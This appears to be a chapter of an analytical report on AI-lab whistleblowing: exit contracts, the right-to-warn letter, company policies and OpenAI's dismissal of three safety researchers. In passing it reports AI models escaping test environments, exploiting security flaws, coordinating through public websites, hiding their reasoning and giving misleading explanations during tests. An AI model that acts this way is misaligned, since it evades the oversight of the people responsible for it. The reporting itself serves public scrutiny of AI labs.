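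Knowledge from inside a lab also goes out of date. A researcher who leaves just before a new training method appears may describe a company that has since changed. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that the rigour OpenAI needs is much greater than "even a few months ago", so an account from the spring could already be misleading. Kokotajlo had left a year before *AI 2027* appeared, but his method relied on public trends, which go out of date more slowly than secrets. A company's habits also usually change more slowly than its models.

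Confidentiality lets departing employees state a conclusion without giving the evidence, and readers can't tell whether any exists. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an extreme case from February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" without giving a specific reason for leaving. He may have been bound by contract or simply preferred not to explain. Confidentiality also hides reassuring facts, such as an internal test that went better than expected, so it doesn't obviously make readers more alarmed. When a former employee makes a specific claim about conduct, as Kokotajlo did about Bing, the company can deny it and reporters can investigate.

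Critics raised the issue of financial interests soon after Robinson's essay. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on the essay, quotes a proposal that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The rule would be sensible because readers could judge what the person gave up and what they still stand to gain. Aschenbrenner had founded an AI investment firm by the time his essay came out, and by 2025 it managed over $1.5 billion. He is betting on his own forecast, which suggests he believes it, but the essay also advertised his firm.

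Coxon's interests are more mixed. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer gained from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised at least as harshly as Anthropic. In November Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Coxon gives up no money until he carries out the pledge, but it weakens the suggestion that he spoke for profit.

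A new employer can give someone a motive to criticise the old one. Leike joined a direct competitor soon after complaining about OpenAI. Schulman made the same move but praised OpenAI, and Coxon attacked both firms while saying he was leaving the industry. Where a person went next is worth checking, but in these cases it doesn't predict what they said. Some departures have nothing to do with dangerous models. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, so counting her among the people who fear AI would be a mistake.

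The most serious difficulty may be that many of these people know one another. Three of the six members of Coxon's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad went on to work at AI labs. One of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026 and wrote that "we may not survive this". Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's testing for national security threats, came to parties at the shared house in London where Coxon lived. Avital Balwit, now Amodei's chief of staff and Aschenbrenner's wife, also visited. Coxon noticed when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and took advice from people in AI safety before he spoke out. Five warnings from such a circle are weaker evidence than five from strangers, because the people giving them are less likely to have reached their views independently.

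The warnings could still be right, since specialists in any field tend to know each other and read the same books, and epidemiologists who trained together can be right about an epidemic. Coxon had also resisted the circle for years, and a friend who tried to talk him out of pre-training on safety grounds had failed. A better test is whether people outside the circle, with different interests, reach the same view when they see the same evidence. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang had far more to lose from a slowdown than Coxon had to gain, and he had not worked inside either lab.

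### What lawmakers did after Coxon's post

Coxon's post had over 115 million views within about a day. The reaction in Washington was broader than after earlier warnings, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Democrats led the reaction, including Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates money to federal agencies, and Mark Kelly, a possible presidential candidate. Some Republicans joined them, including Anna Paulina Luna, who asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI, and Ted Cruz, who said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

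Much of this was under way before Coxon resigned. Thune had said in July that he had been working on legislation "for quite a while", and a bipartisan House group had proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models that month. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after the post, too soon for the post to have caused it. OpenAI endorsed mandatory national rules the same day, citing concern that AI could speed up its own development.

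Coxon probably made lawmakers pay attention sooner and gave them a reason to speak publicly. His influence does not show that he was right, since a mistaken warning could have spread as fast. Senators who wrote to OpenAI that week asked about things investigators could check. Josh Hawley wanted details of the Hugging Face attack, and Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate with one another.

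## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the contracts behind it

In May 2024, Piper (2024) revealed one reason why so few former OpenAI employees criticised the company. The Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement that combined an ordinary confidentiality clause with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company for life. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that the ban applied even to criticism based on public facts.

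People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Piper, quoted by Willison (2024), estimated that the equity was likely worth millions of dollars and wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it.

That secrecy misled outsiders, because anyone who did not know about the agreement would have found former staff's silence far too reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader in 2023 thought there was a 30% chance that OpenAI was hiding a serious safety problem. If former staff were free to talk, and there was an 80% chance that at least one would have revealed such a problem, hearing nothing should lower the reader's estimate to about 8%. If the agreement cut that 80% to 10%, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 28%.

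### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Kokotajlo refused to sign. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI labs, estimates that he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth.

The day after Piper's article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that earlier exit documents had contained the provision, said he was embarrassed, and claimed not to have known about it. Piper then published a follow-up based on leaked documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* discusses that follow-up. Altman's signature was on papers that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but the leak made his on-the-record account harder to believe.

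The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because employees deciding whether to sign could not know that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo's refusal was still a costly signal, because he stood to lose the money until OpenAI made its promise, and he had refused before then.

### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, a letter on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers went to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter mentioned a formal complaint and urged the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from contacting regulators. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs* reports the main allegation,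 that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. An employee who thought OpenAI had misled investors about a model could therefore have risked her equity by reporting it to the SEC.

The public learned about this confidential complaint from a leak. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, The Washington Post got it from a source in Congress. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, then wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had removed the restrictive terms and to request copies of the new agreements by 15 August (Grassley, 2024). The complaint did not describe any model, but investigators could check its central claim by reading the contracts.

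### Who signed the letter and what they argued

On 4 June 2024, between the Vox article and the SEC complaint, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, but only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. All four signatories then at OpenAI stayed anonymous, less than three weeks after Altman's apology. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

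The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that the public does not. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

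The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example. They think it is unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and warned a government body, because she might not have been reporting a violation of any law. California and the European Union have adopted protections since the letter, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises them for lab staff.

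### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. The first was that a company would not use agreements to prevent criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. This would have ended OpenAI's exit terms. It would not have protected unvested shares, and it left confidentiality agreements in force, so a former employee could have called the company reckless but not published the test results behind that judgment.

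The letter also asked companies to create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. But a message's contents can still identify its sender. If only six people saw a test result, a report about it must have come from one of them. The letter did not name the independent organisation, which would need deep access to a company's systems to judge a technical complaint. METR got that kind of access at Anthropic only in October 2026.

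The third principle called for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns about risks with the same bodies or the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. This could be a large exception, since a company initially decides what it treats as a trade secret, which might include an unreleased model's test scores.

Under the last principle, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with an adequate anonymous process if one existed. If there was none, staff should remain free to go to the public. This gave companies a reason to create a good process, since staff would then have to try it before speaking to a reporter.

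Under this principle, Tarn could still have punished Ines for the leak behind the 12 March story if it had an adequate process that she had not tried. If she had gone to the safety committee and then the state regulator instead, she could have argued for going public once both had failed to act. But the signatories did not set a deadline or say who decides that a process has failed. If the regulator was still considering her report in September, Tarn would already have released the model.

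If staff followed these steps, disclosures would probably be fewer and later but better, because someone who has already tried internal channels and a regulator has dates, messages and perhaps a company's reply that a reporter can check.

### Trade secrets, security and mistaken staff

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. In September 2025, however, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which includes such protections. Supporters of the letter can reply that its proposals protect trade secrets and send most concerns to boards and regulators, who can keep them confidential. An employee can also usually describe a danger without explaining how to copy the model.

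This reply is weaker when the design itself is the alleged danger. Critics of Astra worried that recurrent depth would hide the model's reasoning, and an insider could hardly have warned the public about that without revealing the technique. She would instead need to tell a regulator or evaluator authorized to see the design, but Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model architecture.

A related objection is that public disclosures could help attackers, for example by explaining how a model evaded its monitors. Asking staff to go to boards and regulators first reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the last principle allows publication if those bodies fail. The employee would then have to judge how much detail was necessary, perhaps without knowing how an attacker could use it.

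Staff can also misjudge risks, as when an engineer sees one alarming log without knowing about the tests that explain it. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, suggested protecting a person who "reasonably believes" that a disclosure concerns a substantial and specific danger. The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees.

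In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked AI companies about their whistleblowing policies. In the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that they protected reports made in good faith or with reasonable cause.

That standard protects people who make honest mistakes, but it does not make their claims more accurate. A committee that can see all the tests may spend only a few hours on a mistaken report. If the report goes to a newspaper, millions of people may believe it before anyone corrects it. This is a good reason to try private channels first, as long as staff can trust the people who run them.

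### The policies that companies wrote

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its policy for raising concerns, a three-page document. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists seven weaknesses that could deter a well-informed employee from using it. One was that the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, controlled the process. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made the same criticism and noted that most OpenAI staff could be dismissed at will, losing valuable future payouts.

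By January 2026 OpenAI had expanded the policy to 13 pages, and AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had already been working on the revision when AIWI sent its findings. The company now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Concerns about AI safety have their own category, and subject experts review them. The policy still does not explain how to appeal, whether its promises against retaliation are legally binding, or how well the system works.

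Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 and later published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety rules. Google DeepMind told FLI that its whistleblowing policy was public and pointed to Google's general code of conduct, but AIWI did not count this as a published policy. xAI described a private policy that covered only violations of laws and regulations, a limit that the right-to-warn signatories had complained about.

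The survey answers can also make protections look broader than they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the answer that they fully protected staff who took concerns outside the company in certain circumstances, such as when internal channels failed. The question gave regulators, journalists and civil society groups as examples of outsiders. But OpenAI noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws, so an employee who relied on its answer and called a journalist might have taken a serious risk. It also said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, and that it used non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agreed not to criticise each other.

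OpenAI has therefore accepted most of the letter's requests on criticism, but has not promised to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort. The difference mattered in October 2026, when the company dismissed researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

A policy that protects reports of broken safety commitments is also less useful when those commitments are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The researchers found the wording so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. An employee may therefore struggle to prove that her employer has broken one.

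### How scorecards rate the companies

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy. A year later, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that two out of nine companies had done so. Its panel of seven experts graded the companies in six areas, and the table gives the grades for governance and accountability.

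| Company | Published a whistleblowing policy? | Governance grade, July 2026 | Examples from FLI's record of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B | No reported cases since mid-2025 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | Dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned erotica feature; OpenAI cited sexual discrimination, which she denies |
| Google DeepMind | No, but shared some details | C− | An engineer claims Google dismissed him for protesting against military work; Google disputes this |
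| Meta | No, but shared some details | D+ | Enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | Dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault |
| xAI | No | F | Staff leaked documents in 2025 about a project to record their faces |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | No | F | No reported cases |

Three of the four measures behind the grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Reviewers could weigh the measures as they liked. Russell, who had endorsed the right-to-warn letter, sat on the seven-member panel, and AIWI helped research the policies. Both were likely to favour strong protections, though FLI published the evidence so that readers can check it.

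AIWI called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive in January 2026, but FLI gave it 6 for its AI-specific provisions, compared with 10 for Anthropic's. OpenAI lost points partly because its policy gave less protection to staff who report that the company has deceived evaluators, regulators or the public. Such reports may be the most valuable ones for readers trying to learn about unreleased models. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on some other measures, such as their standards for investigating complaints.

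Meta's case shows what OpenAI's old clause could have done. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. After she wrote a memoir about the company, an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. FLI's reviewers marked Meta down because its conduct didn't match the reasonably good answers it had given them about its whistleblowing policy.

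Few of the recorded cases are about dangerous models, so they are weak evidence of how a company would treat an engineer with a safety warning. A lack of cases is also hard to interpret. Staff at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral may have had nothing to report, or they may have been afraid to speak up. FLI treats a lack of leaks as a sign that a company deals with concerns internally, but a company could also prevent leaks by intimidating its staff.

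### What staff say about internal channels

FLI suggests that a better test of a company's culture is whether at least 70% of staff agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on the nine companies includes no such survey.

AIWI has tried to collect the information itself by interviewing current and former insiders. *Call on AI Companies*, part of its campaign for companies to publish their policies, reports that many employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One interviewee felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using the official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. The campaign gives no figure for "many", and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues.

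AIWI's larger survey, designed with Coventry University, is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks them whether they know how to raise concerns, what stops them, and which channels they would use. In June 2026 AIWI was still collecting responses, so it had no sample size or results to report. Respondents do not have to name their employer. To exclude impostors, AIWI recruits through trusted contacts and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

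The results will be hard to generalise even if every respondent is genuine. Suppose 40% of a lab's 1,000 employees distrust its internal channels. If 5% of those people respond and 2% of the others do, the survey will have 20 distrustful respondents and 12 trusting ones, so 63% will appear to distrust the channels. But if the distrustful employees are also afraid of surveys and only 1% of them respond, the figure will be 25%. Without knowing who declined to answer, readers can't tell which way the survey is biased. A company could avoid much of this problem by surveying all its staff and publishing the response rate, but staff would have to trust their employer to keep their answers anonymous.

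AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reporting is riskier than reporting externally. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about 95% of the retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

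### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Far more lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement on tools for pacing AI development, but its request was to the US government, not their employers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 by 2 August.

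A copy of the list saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. OpenAI itself supported the idea, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nanda signed both this statement and the right-to-warn letter.

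The 867 named signatories are good evidence that a substantial number of insiders think the world may need to slow AI development. The count does not show what share of staff agree. If a company had 5,000 employees, 533 signatures would be about 11%, and the rest would include people who disagreed, had not heard of the statement, or never sign petitions. Comparing signature counts between companies is also misleading, because Google employs far more people than Anthropic and most Google employees do not work on AI.

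The signatures were not independent either. An employee who saw that her chief executive had signed might have joined in because it seemed safe or expected. Not every signatory knew much about unreleased models. The list includes a recruiter, sales staff and a content producer alongside leading researchers. Signing was also weak evidence of how worried someone was, since it carried little risk at a company whose leaders agreed. Amodei signed, and so did Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest within two months.

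The share of people who sign anonymously may be more informative about how safe staff feel. Just under a quarter of the first-day signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names. In another 2026 letter, Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic in a dispute with the US defence secretary. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reported that it had over 450 signatures, all from verified current employees, and that about half were anonymous. In the right-to-warn letter, which criticised employers directly, four of the five current employees were anonymous. These figures are consistent with staff hiding their names more often when their employer might object, although five people are very few and the letters were about different subjects.

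## Dismissals of staff accused of leaking

When a company dismisses someone for mishandling information, remaining staff learn something about what it will punish. OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers on those grounds, in April 2024 and October 2026. In both cases the researchers had already criticised the company, and they disputed the accusation.

### Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI accused Leopold Aschenbrenner of leaking. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In a podcast interview that June, he gave two other possible reasons for his dismissal: he had written a memo attacking OpenAI's cybersecurity, and he had refused to sign the staff letter calling on the board to resign after it removed Altman. Mowshowitz summarised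 the interview in *OpenAI #8* and warned that it was only one side of the story. OpenAI had not responded to it more than a week later.

Both accounts could be true. Aschenbrenner admits that he sent a document outside the company, and outsiders can't judge whether it was harmless without reading it. But an employer can dismiss a critic for a breach that it would have forgiven in someone else.

### The investigation after the Astra report

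Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper that urged companies to keep models' chains of thought readable. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist.

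Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal by August. He told The Wall Street Journal he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak had a different reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. OpenAI had made Korbak its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. They communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. At least two of the three researchers therefore had work-related reasons to talk to Greenblatt, whom OpenAI came to suspect.

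The Information published its article about Astra's design on 1 September. In a letter of 9 September published by his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI how "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents, which he probably could not have asked before the article appeared.

Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak, which suggests the article contained some inside information, since a company has less reason to look for the source of a story it considers invented. Security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which are deleted after a chosen time. About a week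 later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October.

If OpenAI's suspicion was right, someone at the company told Greenblatt about Astra's design, and Greenblatt told a reporter. Greenblatt denies being the source and told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. His denial doesn't cover what the researchers told him, but all three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, and Redwood both said they take confidentiality seriously.

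### What each side gave as the reason

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that the complaint was about how he communicated with METR, that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an implied accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders also cited the pair's use of disappearing messages.

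Wang was told a different reason for her dismissal, that she had accessed an executive's email. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes her explanation. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they did not. Her phone showed the executive's messages mixed with her own, and she says she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

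OpenAI first told the Journal that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. "Accessing" seems to fit Wang's case, but a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did afterwards, or had another reason that neither she nor the company has described.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They also warned that the way OpenAI had handled the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

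OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the letter's recommendations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct"; this charge was more serious than the earlier ones but no more specific.

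| Matter | Reported and undisputed | Alleged | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR; he also used Signal, which it had not approved | OpenAI: the researchers mishandled sensitive information | What they sent, and whether any of it was secret |
| Wang and the email | She still had access to an executive's inbox | Wang: she opened one message by mistake and reported it | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access |
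| The Astra leak | OpenAI investigated it and fired three of the people it questioned | Balesni: investigators suspected Greenblatt, who denies it | Who spoke to The Information |
| Motive | All three had publicly criticised OpenAI or the pace of AI development | The researchers: OpenAI fired them for their safety work; OpenAI: it did not | How OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules |

### Punishment for leaking or for dissent

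Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that the stated reasons looked like a pretext because they were weak and different for each person, yet OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. He also noted the Journal's report that the firings came out of a leak investigation. An investigation helps explain the timing, because a company that suspects a group of people has reason to confront them before they can compare notes. The reasons would also differ if investigators searched several people's records and found a different breach in each.

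The researchers' earlier criticism of OpenAI can be used to argue both for and against the view that the firings were retaliation. Mowshowitz collected some of their recent posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni had written, while at OpenAI, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so. If OpenAI wanted to punish criticism, it could have acted on those posts. But firing someone over a post would have looked much worse than firing them over a broken rule, so a manager who wanted the critics gone might have waited for a rule to enforce.

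How suspicious the disappearing messages are depends on how many innocent people use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators think an employee is 10% likely to have leaked, and that 90% of leakers delete their messages automatically. Finding the setting on the employee's phone should raise that likelihood to only 14% if 60% of innocent staff use it too, but to 50% if 10% do. Korbak told the Journal that automatic deletion is basic good practice throughout Silicon Valley, which would put OpenAI closer to the first case. The setting also destroys evidence that could have cleared him. OpenAI said that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

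All three were also outspoken, but a sincere leak investigation would fall mostly on critics, because people who worry about safety are more likely to know outside safety researchers. Suppose 200 employees had broken the rule about Signal and 20 of them were known critics. If OpenAI had picked three of the 200 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is less than one in 1,000. But investigators looking for a leak to a safety researcher would start with the people who talked to him. If ten employees did, and eight were critics, three picked at random from that group would all be critics 47% of the time.

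The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned. If some of them had used Signal with outsiders in the same way but kept their jobs because they were less critical, the researchers' account would be much more likely. OpenAI's account would be much more likely if nobody else had broken the rules as often or as seriously. The company has that information but has not published it.

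OpenAI says it has stayed silent because it generally keeps employment matters private. That privacy protects the three researchers, though, and Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns. OpenAI may have other reasons for saying little, such as the risk of a lawsuit or of revealing more about the design it wants to protect. METR might also be able to say whether Korbak's messages to its staff went beyond what the investigation needed, but it declined to comment to NPR, and it depends on OpenAI for access.

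The letter the three published is weaker evidence of sincerity than Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, because they had already lost their jobs and had reputations to defend. Their posts from before the firings are better evidence than the letter, because they wrote them under their own names while OpenAI could still dismiss them.

A related dispute is whether OpenAI broke its word to evaluators. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who help AI whistleblowers, point out that OpenAI signed up to independent evaluation in the White House accord on 29 September and fired the researchers two days later. They see the firings as proof that companies police their staff and not themselves. A company can sincerely want evaluators to see its records and still insist that staff use approved channels, but staff then need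 to know which channels are approved. Korbak says OpenAI still needs clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors.

### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. The lawmakers wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

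By the start of December there was no public sign of a reply from OpenAI, though it may have answered privately. It had replied on 31 August to an earlier letter from Representative Casar about the Hugging Face attack. Casar's office published his verdict that this earlier reply was "insufficient", partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted.

Individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter, but that may soon matter less. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will be able to subpoena witnesses and documents when Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the file from the leak investigation, including how OpenAI dealt with the others it questioned, and could question the three under oath.

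### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Two days before the firings, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures. DT Next's syndicated version, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, has a slightly misleading headline, since the executives read the warning and rejected it.

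The evidence is better than for the letter about Q*, because the Times reporters saw the messages. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which may bias its coverage, but the company could easily expose a forged or badly misquoted email. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and needed to move faster on security.

Until then, outsiders had heard about a different set of warnings. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had missed signs, weeks before the attack, that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The employees' emails were earlier and showed that executives had made a choice. Casar, a member of Congress, had formally asked OpenAI about the attack. According to the Democrats' October letter, OpenAI's reply at the end of August did not mention the emails,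 so he learned of them from a newspaper.

The employees appear to have been right that better monitoring would have helped. On 29 October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on records of the attack, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That test was easier than detecting the attack as it happened, because the engineers already knew what it looked like. Hindsight also makes the warnings seem more convincing, as it does with famous leaks. Without knowing how many similar emails warned of problems that never occurred, nobody can say how strongly the executives should have reacted to these.

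California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices. He accused the company of having a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the state can seek internal messages, so more evidence may come out in court without an employee leaking it.

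### Whether staff became quieter

A chilling effect occurs when people who could lawfully or usefully speak stay silent because they fear the consequences. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening. The three are well placed to hear about such fears from friends at the company. But they also have an interest in showing that their dismissals did harm, and the colleagues most likely to contact them are probably those who were most upset.

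The firings can discourage staff from speaking to outsiders even if OpenAI's account of them is true. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so employees can't rely on OpenAI's assurances. An engineer who believes there is a one-in-five chance that the company punished dissent may decide not to risk asking an evaluator an awkward question. If OpenAI's accusations are true, making them more precise would reassure her, because she would know what to avoid.

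Leaks to the press did not stop. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling to control some unreleased models. Sources said some models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations during tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*. Casar responded that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly.

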